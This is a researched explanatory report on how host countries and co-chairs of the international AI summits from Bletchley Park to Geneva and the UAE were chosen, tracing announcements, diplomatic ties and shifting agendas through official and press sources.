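# How hosts and co-chairs are chosen for the international AI summits

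## What are the AI summits, and who has hosted them?

The AI summits are international meetings at which heads of government, ministers, technology companies and researchers discuss artificial intelligence and how to govern it. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since. Switzerland will hold the fifth in Geneva in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is due to hold the sixth in 2028. The agenda has widened since the first summit. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, wanted to draw attention to the speed of AI development and the safety risks that came with it, according to *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a file of internal papers on holding a summit in Switzerland from UVEK, the Swiss ministry for environment, transport, energy and communications, and EDA, the foreign ministry, made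 public under freedom of information law. The Paris summit focused on using AI in the public interest and on presenting France as a technology centre. By New Delhi, the agenda ranged from the energy consumption of AI systems to retraining workers.

Attendance varies by year. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union at Bletchley Park, including the United States and China. In New Delhi, 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the closing declaration (Indian Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Most of the Bletchley countries were among them, but Nigeria and Türkiye were not. The rank of attendees also varies. UVEK and EDA classify Bletchley Park and Paris as summits of heads of state and government, and Seoul as a more modest meeting of ministers. Companies attend alongside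 governments. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes five days that brought together heads of state, policymakers and the chief executives of the largest technology firms.

No treaty founded the series, and it has no membership list, no permanent secretariat and no written rule on hosting. The nearest thing to a founding act is Sunak's statement to the Bletchley meeting on 2 November 2023 that those present had agreed to make it "the first of a series of international safety summits" (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Each host's officials organise their own summit, and the next host's officials start again. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo written shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) saw some merit in this. Each host could fit the summit to its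 own priorities, which helped to win the attention of political leaders, but it also made the summits inconsistent. Eighteen months later, in a publication with the same title, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found that the series still relied on informal governance, agendas driven by the host and an ad hoc secretariat.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, is more optimistic, describing a shift from ad hoc gatherings to a more structured, recurring process. The summits do recur, but not on a fixed schedule, and the gap between them has grown from under seven months to sixteen.

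### The six summits

| Official name | Place | Dates | Host | Co-chair | Naming of the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | None | Convened the first summit itself |
| AI Seoul Summit | Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea | United Kingdom (as "co-host") | 1 November 2023, Bletchley Park |
| AI Action Summit | Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France | India | 1 November 2023, Bletchley Park |
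| AI Impact Summit | New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | India | None named | 11 February 2025, Paris |
| Geneva AI Summit 2027 | Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | United Arab Emirates, by Emirati accounts | 19 February 2026, New Delhi |
| Not yet settled | United Arab Emirates | 2028 | United Arab Emirates | None named | 4 February 2026, Dubai |

Some sources give different dates for two of these summits. The Paris programme began on 6 February with two days on science and a cultural weekend, and only the last two days were for the leaders. ITU's report, published before the New Delhi summit, gives its dates as 19–20 February, while The Week's *Switzerland to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) gives the full five days.

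The summits' names also cause confusion, because every host so far has chosen a new one and the series as a whole has none. Older names are sometimes applied to later summits. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Abdullah bin Zayed meets Swiss Confederation President* (2026) uses India's name, AI Impact Summit, for the Geneva meeting. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM) identifies the meeting by number in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), calling it the fifth international summit dedicated to AI governance.

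### Hosts, co-chairs and namings

Governments use the words for these roles loosely, and sometimes to their own advantage. The following senses keep them apart:

- Host: the state on whose territory a summit takes place and which organises it. France was the host of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The host also carries much of the cost, which UVEK and EDA put at 13 million euros for France, security aside.
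- Co-chair: a second state that shares the chairing of a summit or of its leaders' session. India had this role in Paris, where Prime Minister Narendra Modi chaired alongside President Emmanuel Macron.
- Sitting host: the state organising the summit that is under way or comes next. In December 2026 that is Switzerland.
- Outgoing host: the state that held the previous summit, at present India.
- Incoming host: the state due to hold the summit after the sitting host's. The United Arab Emirates is in this position until the Geneva summit is over.
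- Naming: the first public statement, by someone with authority to make it, that a state will host. Modi's announcement in Paris on 11 February 2025 that India would hold the next summit, reported by the Embassy of India in Paris (2025), is a plain case.

Official texts sometimes write "co-host" where "co-chair" would be clearer. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* uses "co-host" for Britain's role in the Seoul summit, which took place in South Korea. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, announced South Korea and France as hosts of later summits in her opening speech at Bletchley Park, published as *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*.

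The date Switzerland was named host is less obvious, because its government had talked about hosting for months. The headline of the Swiss government's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) sounds final, but the text says only that the Federal Council, the country's seven-member government, intends to host. Seven months later, the Council confirmed that intention and said a final decision would come at the Delhi summit, according to the Swiss government's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). The naming therefore dates from 19 February 2026, when President Guy Parmelin made the announcement in New Delhi. The Swiss government's *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026) states that Switzerland "will host" the summit.

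In the Emirati case, by contrast, the statement came before the ceremony. Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026), which carries a report by the state news agency WAM, places the announcement at the New Delhi summit. But the UAE foreign ministry had already written, in its note on a meeting with Parmelin in Dubai on 4 February, that the country was "set to host in 2028". A foreign ministry can speak for its own state, so Dubai is the better answer to where the UAE was named host. The note also treats Geneva 2027 as scheduled, but that was not the UAE's to announce, and the Swiss government was still describing the decision as open.

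Whether the Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit is less clear, and for now the claim rests on Emirati statements. The WAM report states outright that they will. Parmelin was more guarded in New Delhi, where he called the Emirates the "incoming host" for 2028 and a "partner for the Geneva summit", as quoted in ThePrint's *Switzerland to host next edition of AI summit* (2026). According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi meets President of Swiss Confederation*, Switzerland had announced an interest in partnering with the Emirates to host. BAKOM's announcement of August 2026 gives the venue, the theme and the name of the summit's delegate, but mentions no co-chair.

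### Other AI meetings in Geneva

Two UN gatherings on AI also meet in Geneva, and neither belongs to the series.

ITU has run the AI for Good Global Summit since 2017, and UVEK and EDA put its attendance at more than 5,000 people. The summit has a permanent organiser in its home city, so it doesn't need a new host country each year. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance grew out of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement among UN member states on digital policy, and first met in Geneva in July 2026. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports on an appearance there by Albert Rösti, the Federal Council member who heads UVEK.

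The three events are easily confused. AI for Good took place in the same week as the Dialogue (Euronews, *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva*, 2026), and Rösti also spoke there, using his opening address to promote the 2027 summit. The Indian news agency ANI then conflated the two. Its report, *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026), lists ITU and UN partners as co-hosts of the 2027 summit, whereas the Swiss government names two of its own ministries as the organisers. ANI also calls the event the "World Summit on AI", which is not its official name.

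Switzerland has blurred the line a little itself. It recently supported AI for Good as a co-host, and its officials planned from the start to put their own summit next to ITU's. UVEK and EDA expected this to save money, since many of the people they wanted would already be in Geneva and ITU's event could supply the surrounding programme. Their papers give 21–25 June 2027 for AI for Good. The Geneva AI Summit falls on the first two of those days, at Palexpo, the exhibition centre that ITU also uses. ITU nonetheless treats them as separate events: in ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026), a chart of AI for Good's growth marks both the UN Dialogue and the Swiss summit apart from ITU's own meetings. (The chart calls the latter the "Swiss AI Action Summit", borrowing the French name.)

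Other governments also hold meetings with similar titles that are not part of the series running from Bletchley Park to Geneva. After the New Delhi summit, *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, reported that Ireland and Saudi Arabia had each announced a "Global AI Summit" for later in 2026. IAPP expected these to be more regional in focus.

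### The missing rule

By the end of each of the four summits held so far, the next host had already been announced. Since the New Delhi summit, the hosts of the next two have been known. All five countries chosen to host after Britain attended the first summit at Bletchley Park, but so did 22 others that have not been chosen, so attendance does little to explain the choice.

The official texts do not explain how hosts are chosen either. The New Delhi Declaration, which has 92 endorsements, does not say who should host next or how to decide. Velasco and Martinet's 2025 memo calls the selection process ad hoc. UVEK and EDA, which wanted the summit for Geneva, told the Federal Council in June 2025 that no formal process existed for appointing hosts. They wrote that an informal process had emerged, with "a kind of troika" of the previous, current and next hosts.

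## How were South Korea and France chosen in 2023?

Britain announced the next two hosts before the delegates at Bletchley Park had debated anything. Near the end of her opening speech on the morning of 1 November 2023, Donelan said South Korea would host in six months and France in a year. She gave no reason for either choice. A Reuters report, carried by The Korea Times as *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits* (2023), was online by 11.24 a.m. London time.

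All three governments had prepared for the announcement. The UK government's press release that day included statements from France and South Korea. A spokesperson for the French presidency wrote that France would be "happy to host the next in person Summit", and a Korean spokesperson wrote that the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, was "delighted" with the co-hosting role. The office of South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, made its own announcement the same day, according to The Korea Times' *Yoon to attend global AI Safety Summit by videoconference* (2023). South Korea was also on the programme as the next co-host, with opening and closing statements at the ministers' meeting.

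The delegates did not choose the hosts. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says that participants "committed to meet again in future" but only "welcomed news" that South Korea and France had agreed to host. The press release is less clear about this, claiming that consensus on international cooperation "sees next summit hosts confirmed".

Britain most likely arranged the hosting with South Korea and France separately, either by asking them or by accepting their offers. Other governments may have known, since their officials had negotiated the summit's declaration before it began and could have discussed future hosts in the same talks. The summit's official texts do not mention any such consultation.

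The early announcement also meant that South Korea and France accepted the role before anyone knew which questions the first summit would leave open. Participants at that summit then named eight subjects for future sessions, including whether to turn companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties and whether developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it.

### What the two countries agreed to do

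South Korea's role was much smaller than France's. South Korea had agreed to co-host a "mini virtual summit" with Britain within six months, while France was to host the next full summit in person, a year after Bletchley Park. In her speech, Donelan left out the words "mini" and "virtual" and did not mention that Britain would co-host.

Yoon's office expected the mini summit to check on progress before the "second conference" a year later. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, in *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023), called it an interim review that would also cover the agenda for the second summit, meaning the French one. Today's usual numbering, with Seoul second and Paris third, came later.

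The Korean government presented the role as much more important at home. Back in Seoul on 7 November, Lee told reporters that Korea would do its utmost to "become the center of international discussions on AI norms", as quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Leads Global AI Norm Discussions... Hosts AI Safety Summit*. In a release the next day, the ministry announced that Korea was becoming "a global leader in normative discussions on AI", and Lee spoke of a "heavy responsibility" now that the country was taking a central role as host of "the next AI Safety Summit". According to a note earlier in the release, the summit would be a teleconference.

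The ministry also said that Korea's role as the next host had led many countries to request meetings with its delegation during the summit, and that they wanted Korea to look for new agenda items. Lee used the attention to promote low-power AI chips, a subject of interest to a country with a large semiconductor industry. The ministry was describing its own success and may have exaggerated the demand, but its account shows what the Korean government thought a host could gain, even from a short video meeting.

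French ministers linked the summit to industrial policy. Aitken's *France to host next AI safety summit* reports that Jean-Noël Barrot, then the digital minister, called France "a European leader" in AI development, and that the finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, pointed to a pledge of 500 million euros to support "global AI players". The French presidency's statement in the British press release was more restrained. It welcomed the joint work on the risks of frontier AI models (the most capable ones) and said France was ready to take part.

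### From mini summit to AI Seoul Summit

Three weeks after Bletchley Park, South Korea and the UK still planned to hold a small video meeting. On 22 November 2023, Yoon and Sunak signed the Downing Street Accord, a broad partnership agreement between their countries. Its text, translated from Korean into English in The Asia Business Daily's *Korea-UK Downing Street Agreement*, commits the two countries to co-host the next "Mini Virtual AI Safety Summit".

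By 12 April 2024 the meeting was called the AI Seoul Summit, without the words "mini", "virtual" and "safety" from its earlier name. The Korea Herald's *Seoul, London to co-host summit to discuss potential of AI* (2024) described a two-day "hybrid event". Leaders would meet by video on 21 May, with Yoon and Sunak as co-chairs, and ministers would meet in person in Seoul the next day.

Neither government explained the change when it announced the new format. A separate Korean project probably explains part of it. In September 2023, President Yoon told the UN General Assembly that Korea would host a "Global AI Forum" in support of a new UN organisation for digital rules (*Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol before the 78th Session*, 2023). Just after the Bletchley Park summit, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon warns that disinformation can threaten freedom at AI Safety Summit* (2023) still reported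 the forum and the mini summit as separate plans. In April 2024, the presidential office scheduled the forum for 22 May, the day of the ministers' meeting, and traced it to Yoon's UN speech, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea-UK Joint 'AI Seoul Summit' to be Held from Next Month*.

Judging from the timetable, there was a good case for having the ministers meet in Seoul too, since Korea was already inviting senior officials, company leaders and academics there for the forum. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the forum and the ministers' meeting as technically two conferences. Korea's foreign ministry ran the forum, while the Korean science ministry and its British counterpart ran the ministers' meeting. Both took place at the same location with mostly the same participants.

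Korea also widened the agenda. Bletchley Park had focused on safety, and Seoul would add innovation and inclusivity, said Wang Yun-jong, a deputy director of national security in Yoon's office (Nam, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*). Yoon's science adviser, Park Sang-wook, gave a more national reason for holding the summit, expecting it to lay the groundwork for Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers (The Asia Business Daily, *Presidential Office*).

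The guest list changed much less. Korean officials discussed invitations to the leaders' session mainly with those who had attended the British one, and again left China out of that session, but Chinese representatives attended the ministers' meeting. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed the closing ministerial statement, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The 27 were the 28 countries that had attended Bletchley Park, minus Brazil, China and Ireland, plus Mexico and New Zealand.

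CSIS acknowledged that the meeting drew fewer attendees and less news coverage than Bletchley Park, but thought this normal for an event originally billed as a "mini summit".

### The French delay

"A year from now" meant November 2024. Soon after Bletchley Park, CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* still gave autumn 2024 as the expected date of the French summit. The first sign of a delay came in April 2024, when the UK Government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024) placed the summit "over the next 12 months", which left room for a date in 2025. Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint (2024), still expected it "later in 2024".

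When the Seoul summit closed on 22 May, the British government used France's new name for the next summit, AI Action Summit, but gave no date. A day later, CSIS wrote that France would hold it in early 2025. By 24 July, Pouget (2024) had given the month as February 2025 in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*. The Council of the EU's *AI Action Summit* (2024), a French note circulated to other EU governments in November, gave the final dates of 10–11 February.

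The Paris summit therefore slipped by about three months, to almost nine months after Seoul. The delay ended any prospect of a summit every six months. Reuters and CSIS both reported that the Bletchley participants had agreed to that schedule, but the chair's summary contains only the promise to meet again and the two planned dates.

None of these statements explains the delay. Macron's decision to call a parliamentary election in June 2024 can't have caused it, since CSIS had already reported the move to 2025 in May. The organizers may have moved the summit to avoid the Paris Olympics that summer and the American presidential election in November, but this is a guess.

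The delay has also caused confusion about when France became the host. The French presidency publicly accepted the role in November 2023, but Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* says that France announced it wanted to host more than six months later, just after the Seoul summit. Only the summit's name and the outline of its agenda were new in May 2024. French officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics, and Pouget wrote in July that France had given the risks of frontier AI a lower priority. The November 2023 statement had mentioned little besides those risks. France kept the role while changing both the summit's date and its subject, and no public conditions had been set at Bletchley Park to prevent this.

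### Why South Korea?

The clearest British explanation came in the joint announcement of April 2024, more than five months after South Korea was named. In it, Donelan called the Koreans "perfectly placed with their rich history of technological innovation". Ministers often compliment partners this way, and the description would have suited many of the other countries at Bletchley Park. The Korean spokesperson had said something similar in November 2023, describing Korea as a world leader in technologies like AI and as a country that understood the importance of multilateral cooperation.

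There is much better evidence that South Korea wanted to help write the rules for AI. In New York in September 2022, Yoon called for a new digital order. At the Sorbonne the following June, he proposed an international organisation for digital ethics, preferably led by the UN (Yoon, *Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the Paris Digital Vision Forum*, 2023). In September 2023 he gave the UN speech, and South Korea issued the Digital Bill of Rights, a charter built on freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. At Bletchley Park, Lee repeated the call for a UN body (The Korea Times, *Korea calls for AI reliability at global summit*, 2023). In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) reviewed these earlier speeches and presented the summit as a chance to bring such efforts together.

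Korea was also seeking to host other international events at the time. It had co-hosted a summit on military AI with the Netherlands in February 2023 and was preparing a second meeting in Seoul for 2024. In the Downing Street Accord, Britain welcomed that meeting, and the two countries agreed to cooperate on hosting the third Summit for Democracy. Korea was bidding to hold the 2030 World Expo in Busan, and its delegation asked other governments to support the bid during the meetings at Bletchley Park. A government so keen to host would have been easy to recruit for a summit only six months away. But this evidence doesn't show that Korea asked for the AI summit, or that Britain chose it because of its campaign.

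Yoon's state visit to Britain, which began on 21 November 2023, is another possible factor. Its results included the accord, the start of talks on a new free trade agreement and £21 billion of Korean investment, according to the UK Government's *UK and South Korea to agree new partnership*. In the release, the government also noted that Britain had "handed over the baton" for the next AI summit. The visit came three weeks after South Korea was named, too late to affect the choice, but state visits take months to prepare, so officials from the two countries were probably working on the visit and the summit at the same time. A shared AI summit suited the closer relationship they were planning, but neither the release nor the accord gives the partnership as the reason South Korea was chosen.

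### Why France?

There is even less on record about how France was chosen. Donelan's speech gives no reason for choosing France, and the French presidency said only that it was willing to host. Barrot and Le Maire described the country's strengths in AI, but France already had the role when they did so. *AI Action Summit*, a French foreign ministry page also written after the choice, calls France "a global leader in artificial intelligence" and cites a national strategy dating from 2018, French research and two supercomputers.

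In its commentary after Bletchley Park, CSIS gave more specific reasons for France's importance. It pointed to Mistral AI, a French company that had raised $113 million in its first month and was one of the few outside the United States and Britain with a chance of leading the field. Mistral also gave Europe the technology champion that French and German governments had long wanted, and France was backing AI companies with public money. CSIS also said that France and South Korea both defended international rules, which made them "credible stewards" of AI governance. These are reasons to expect France to use the role well, but CSIS did not claim that they were why Britain offered it.

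The official statements on the 2023 choice do not record who approached whom, when Seoul and Paris agreed, or whether any other government offered to host or turned the role down. No known memoir or parliamentary evidence fills these gaps. It is also unclear why Britain co-hosted the Korean meeting but left France to host the full summit alone.

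## How did India go from co-chair in Paris to host in New Delhi?

France hosted the Paris summit and co-chaired it with India. The earliest known public mention of India's role came on 15 January 2025, less than four weeks before the leaders met, when the French minister Clara Chappaz said after a cabinet meeting that the summit "will be co-chaired with India". Firstpost's *Modi, Macron, Musk & Trump* (2025) carries the Agence France-Presse report of her remark.

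Nine days later, Indian foreign ministry spokesman Randhir Jaiswal told reporters that Macron had invited Modi to co-chair the summit and that "we have accepted the invitation", according to an ANI report on the news site LatestLY. By this account, the host picked its own co-chair. Neither report mentions any consultation with Britain or South Korea.

### When did Macron invite Modi?

Jaiswal did not say when Macron had made the offer. Modi and Macron met in Rio de Janeiro on 18 November 2024, on the sidelines of a G20 summit. In its summary of their talks, the Embassy of India in Paris (2024) wrote that Modi had welcomed Macron's initiative to organise the AI summit, wording that would suit a guest. On 12 December, the French presidency told journalists that it had invited 90 countries, including India, according to ANI's *India very important country; invited for AI Action Summit* (2024).

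At the same briefing, the presidency also said that France was "working very closely with India in the run-up to the summit". This may have been just a courtesy to an Indian news agency, or the two governments may already have been discussing a larger role for India that they were not ready to announce. Macron therefore either made the offer between mid-December and mid-January or made it earlier and kept it quiet. Either way, the public learned of India's role more than a year after France had agreed to host.

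### Why did France choose India?

Neither Chappaz nor Jaiswal gave a reason in the remarks the agencies reported. French officials gave partial reasons in other statements from those weeks. In December, the presidency called India "a very important country", particularly for its potential to make a concrete difference to people's lives. In January, Macron told French ambassadors that the summit would allow a dialogue "with all the powers", and named India as a major nation with a role to play, alongside the United States, China and the Gulf states, according to the Deccan Herald. These are good reasons to invite India, but they would also have justified making China or one of the Gulf states co-chair.

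The relationship between the two governments better explains why France chose India. In the Consulate General of India in Marseille's *Transcript of Special Briefing by Foreign Secretary on Prime Minister's overseas visit* (2025), foreign secretary Vikram Misri notes that Macron was the chief guest at India's Republic Day in January 2024 and that he and Modi met three times that year. France and India also already shared the presidency of the International Solar Alliance, which promotes solar power, and of a coalition on disaster-resilient infrastructure, according to the *India–France Joint Statement on the visit of Hon'ble PM of India* (2025), published on the Indian prime minister's website, PMINDIA. In Paris, Modi said that after the success of the Solar Alliance, it was only natural for the two countries to form a partnership on innovation.

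Macron may also have offered Modi the co-chair title to make sure he came. Magzter's *French-Indian Tango over the Future of AI*, a commentary from the day of the leaders' session, pointed out that the shared chair assured Modi's presence at Macron's side. But Macron had told his ambassadors that Modi would attend before Chappaz announced the co-chair role, and Modi was due in France for a bilateral visit anyway. Unless Macron had already offered the role when he spoke to the ambassadors, he did not need it to get Modi to attend.

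India emphasized the representation of poorer countries more than France did. Macron spoke of India as a power, while Misri, briefing reporters on 7 February, spoke of a technology gap between countries that India wanted to narrow. Modi asked in his opening address for access to AI for all, "especially the Global South", a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The two views were compatible. One of the summit's three main subjects was more inclusive global governance of AI, which France could hardly have pursued with only rich countries as chairs.

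### What happened on 11 February 2025?

In a very short closing speech in Paris, Modi welcomed two French initiatives and asked that the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, take more account of the Global South. In the last line, he said that to build on the summit's momentum, "India would be happy to host the next Summit", according to *PM Modi's Closing Remarks at AI Action Summit* (2025), published on his website, narendramodi.in. He named no date and did not ask the other leaders to agree.

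After Modi's offer, Macron's office confirmed that India "will host" the next summit, according to an agency report that the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder published as *India to host next AI summit* (2025). The time stamps suggest that the confirmation was public little more than an hour after Modi's speech went online, if the newspaper used local time.

The wording became firmer as the day went on. The Press Trust of India reported in the Deccan Herald's *India will be happy to host next AI Action Summit* (2025) that Modi had "offered" to host the next summit. In the Indian government's release, on PMINDIA, Modi announced that India "will be hosting the next AI Summit". In the joint statement, dated 12 February, France "welcomed India's hosting", and nothing in it suggests that hosting had been undecided a day earlier.

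### Had France and India already agreed?

Diplomats sometimes use phrases like Modi's for matters they have already settled, although his sentence, taken alone, sounds like an offer made on the spot. The French presidency also said it was "happy to host" in November 2023, when its role was already arranged.

The best evidence of an earlier arrangement is *India looks to host 4th AI meet between Nov and Jan* (2025), a report from the Indian business site Bizz Buzz. In it, anonymous sources said on Monday 10 February that an announcement might follow on Tuesday, and one said the Indian delegation had proposed to France that India hold the summit between November 2025 and January 2026. This is a single report in garbled English, probably rewritten from another outlet, and its sources did not say whether France had accepted. But they were right about the announcement and the day, which suggests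 they knew what the delegation was planning.

Misri and S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, briefed journalists in Paris on the same day that India had supposedly first offered to host the summit. They said that participation by the Global South would be a priority, and that India would concentrate on innovation, productivity and jobs because its existing laws dealt with the regulation of AI (Hindustan Times' *India to host next AI summit later this year* (2025)). They could have improvised this from India's usual positions, but it is more likely that they came prepared.

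Some documents from the days before the summit point to a late agreement, or at least a private one. On 7 February, Misri briefed reporters on Modi's programme in France, including a visit to a war cemetery in Marseille. His opening remarks covered the co-chair role but not the next summit. On the same day, officials in Brussels circulated the draft declaration to EU governments, in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The draft ends with a list of coming AI events, which includes a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum in Thailand, the World AI Conference and AI for Good, but no summit in India.

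The final version, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 11 February, doesn't have one either. Negotiators had rewritten a sentence about mapping existing AI governance since the draft, so the text was still open to changes, but they left the list of events alone. Perhaps India and France had not finished their talks when the draft went out. They may also have wanted to save the news for Modi to announce, or seen no reason to include it in a declaration that many other governments had to approve.

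France and India had most likely reached an understanding before Modi spoke, and France had at least received a proposal to consider. It is unclear how far in advance this happened. Reports of the January co-chair announcements do not link that role to hosting the next summit, so there is no good evidence that Macron offered Modi both at once.

The other participants had even less say in this choice than in the one at Bletchley Park. The declaration they signed in Paris did not mention India's summit. This omission had a practical advantage, because the United States and Britain refused to sign, as Odisha Bytes reported, and their refusal did not affect who would host next.

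The next host was also announced differently this time. At the end of the Paris summit, India offered to host the next one, and France only confirmed it.

### What did each side gain?

France and India were helping each other with several international events at the time. In the joint statement, Modi offered India's help with France's June 2025 UN Ocean Conference in Nice. He also thanked Macron for his willingness to share France's experience of the 2024 Olympics, since India was bidding for the 2036 Games. France repeated its support for a permanent Indian seat on the UN Security Council. Support for an AI summit in India would have been a modest addition to this list and would have required little of France, which had just finished its own turn as host. However, the statement does not present any of these items as given in return for another. Misri said that the Paris summit added "yet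 another aspect" to a growing partnership (Daily Excelsior, *AI Action Summit adds yet another aspect to growing India-France strategic partnership*).

Sinha (2025), in *India Will Host the Next Global AI Summit*, argues that Modi's government seeks to preside over international forums as "prestige projects", which let it show off national technology schemes to a foreign audience. The model was India's G20 presidency in 2023. India used it, with help from companies and international organisations, to promote its digital public infrastructure, the state-backed systems that Indians use for identification, payments and other services. Modi praised the same systems in his Paris address.

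Sinha also sees a defensive motive. The series was moving away from safety and towards innovation, and a host that continued this shift could attract investment while avoiding scrutiny of its own weak protections against risky uses of AI, such as facial recognition. Sinha is a critic of the government, and the charge of evasion is hard to prove. But Misri and Krishnan told journalists in Paris that India had the laws it needed and wanted to talk about productivity, which is consistent with the charge.

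Sinha nonetheless thought an Indian summit could be useful, because India had the negotiating strength to change the terms of the debate. Sinha also thought India's many languages made it a good place to discuss why AI works so much better in English than in most of them.

### From "later this year" to February 2026

In Paris, Krishnan said India would hold the summit "later this year", meaning 2025. Odisha Bytes attributes the same words to Modi, but they are not in the official text of his speech, so the promise of a 2025 summit came from his officials.

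By 5 August 2025 the summit was scheduled for 19–20 February 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Governance* (2025). The programme later grew to five days. Officials had said the summit would take place in 2025, but the February date was only a few weeks after the window India had reportedly proposed to France, which ran to the end of January 2026.

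The new date also suited another Franco-Indian plan. In February 2025, Modi and Macron had announced that a joint Year of Innovation would open in New Delhi in March 2026. According to their next joint statement, published by PMINDIA (2026), they instead opened it in Mumbai on 17 February, while Macron was in India for the AI summit. Combining the two events spared Macron a second trip, but this may have been a result of the summit's new date rather than a reason for it.

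### A summit without a co-chair

India chaired the New Delhi summit alone, whereas France had shared the chair in Paris. The heading of the Paris declaration reads "Co-chaired by France and India", but the joint statement of February 2026 says only that Macron "participated" in the Indian summit. Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi, lists co-chairs for the Seoul and Paris summits but none for New Delhi.

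The earlier summits set two precedents for choosing a co-chair. Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit as the outgoing host, and following that precedent in 2026 would have meant choosing France. India co-chaired the Paris summit and went on to host the next one, and following that precedent would have meant choosing Switzerland. A Swiss co-chair would have been awkward because Switzerland had not yet formally committed to hosting.

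France had no such difficulty, and it did much of what a partner would do without having the title. Jayaraman's *India and France Host United Nations Event* describes a joint event that the French and Indian missions to the UN held in New York on 16 December 2025 to promote the summit. Asianet Newsable's *2026 declared year of French-Indian innovation ahead of AI Summit* quotes Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for AI, who told ANI that she was there "to help support this partnership between our two countries". India shared some of the preparation by giving foreign governments co-chair positions in the summit's working groups, but it kept the top role for itself.

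Chairing alone suited India's presentation of the event as the first summit of the series in the Global South. That description became standard in Indian commentary. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* (Lele and Pradhan, 2026), a paper from a defence and security think tank in New Delhi, uses it in an opening summary that also praises the summit's "culturally grounded, inclusion-focused framing". French officials took up the theme too. In her speech in New Delhi, Bouverot argued that holding the summit in India sent a message that AI belongs to the whole world and not to a few countries or companies, according to the summary in the Digital Watch Observatory's *Building Trusted AI at Scale* (2026).

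Whether India was the first host from the Global South depends on which meetings count. StratNews Global's *India Preps for First Global South AI Summit* says it was, but the same sentence lists Kigali among the places where the series had already met, which contradicts the claim because Rwanda is also in the Global South. Crowell & Moring also include Rwanda among the earlier hosts. But the Paris declaration lists the Kigali meeting with AI for Good and other outside events, and Carnegie India leaves it out, counting New Delhi as the fourth summit. By that count, which is the usual one, India was the first.

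The claim does not fully explain why India hosted alone. Although a co-chair such as France or Switzerland would have weakened the message, Kenya or Brazil, which both attended the Bletchley Park summit, would have strengthened it. Sinha's point about prestige fits the choice better, since a government that wants to show off its own achievements has little reason to share the chair.

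## How did Switzerland secure the 2027 summit?

Switzerland spent more than a year trying to get the summit. Its officials recorded much of the effort in internal papers, which UVEK and EDA released under freedom of information law. No similar papers have come out for the four earlier hosts, so Geneva is the only case in which outsiders can follow the steps that led to the announcement.

The file contains two main documents, both in German. The first is a discussion paper on whether Switzerland should host a summit, and the second is a proposal to continue the preparations. The ministries sent them to other departments for comment on 27 May and 19 December 2025, so both are drafts, and the Federal Council may have received different versions. The December draft lists the offices consulted, but neither document records their opinions, so it is unclear whether anyone objected. The file also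 includes a draft budget, a brochure for sponsors and a letter from Rösti and the foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis.

The papers are good evidence of what the two ministries planned and when, but weaker evidence of what India thought, because they contain only Swiss impressions of the talks. Both ministries also wanted the summit and were trying to win over their colleagues.

### First approaches

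According to UVEK and EDA, Rösti told other governments at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and again in Paris, that Switzerland was interested in hosting. Only the second occasion is on the public record. In its press release of June 2025, the Swiss government noted that Rösti had attended both summits but mentioned an expression of interest only in Paris. The Swiss Times' *Rösti speaks of opportunities and risks of the technology at AI summit* (2023), a news agency report from Bletchley Park, also doesn't mention an offer to host. It covers his remarks on the Council of Europe's AI convention, which governments were then drafting under a Swiss chair.

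Rösti may have raised the idea privately. According to the report, he was at the summit on 2 November. Britain had named South Korea and France as hosts of the next two summits the day before, so the fourth was the earliest that still needed a host.

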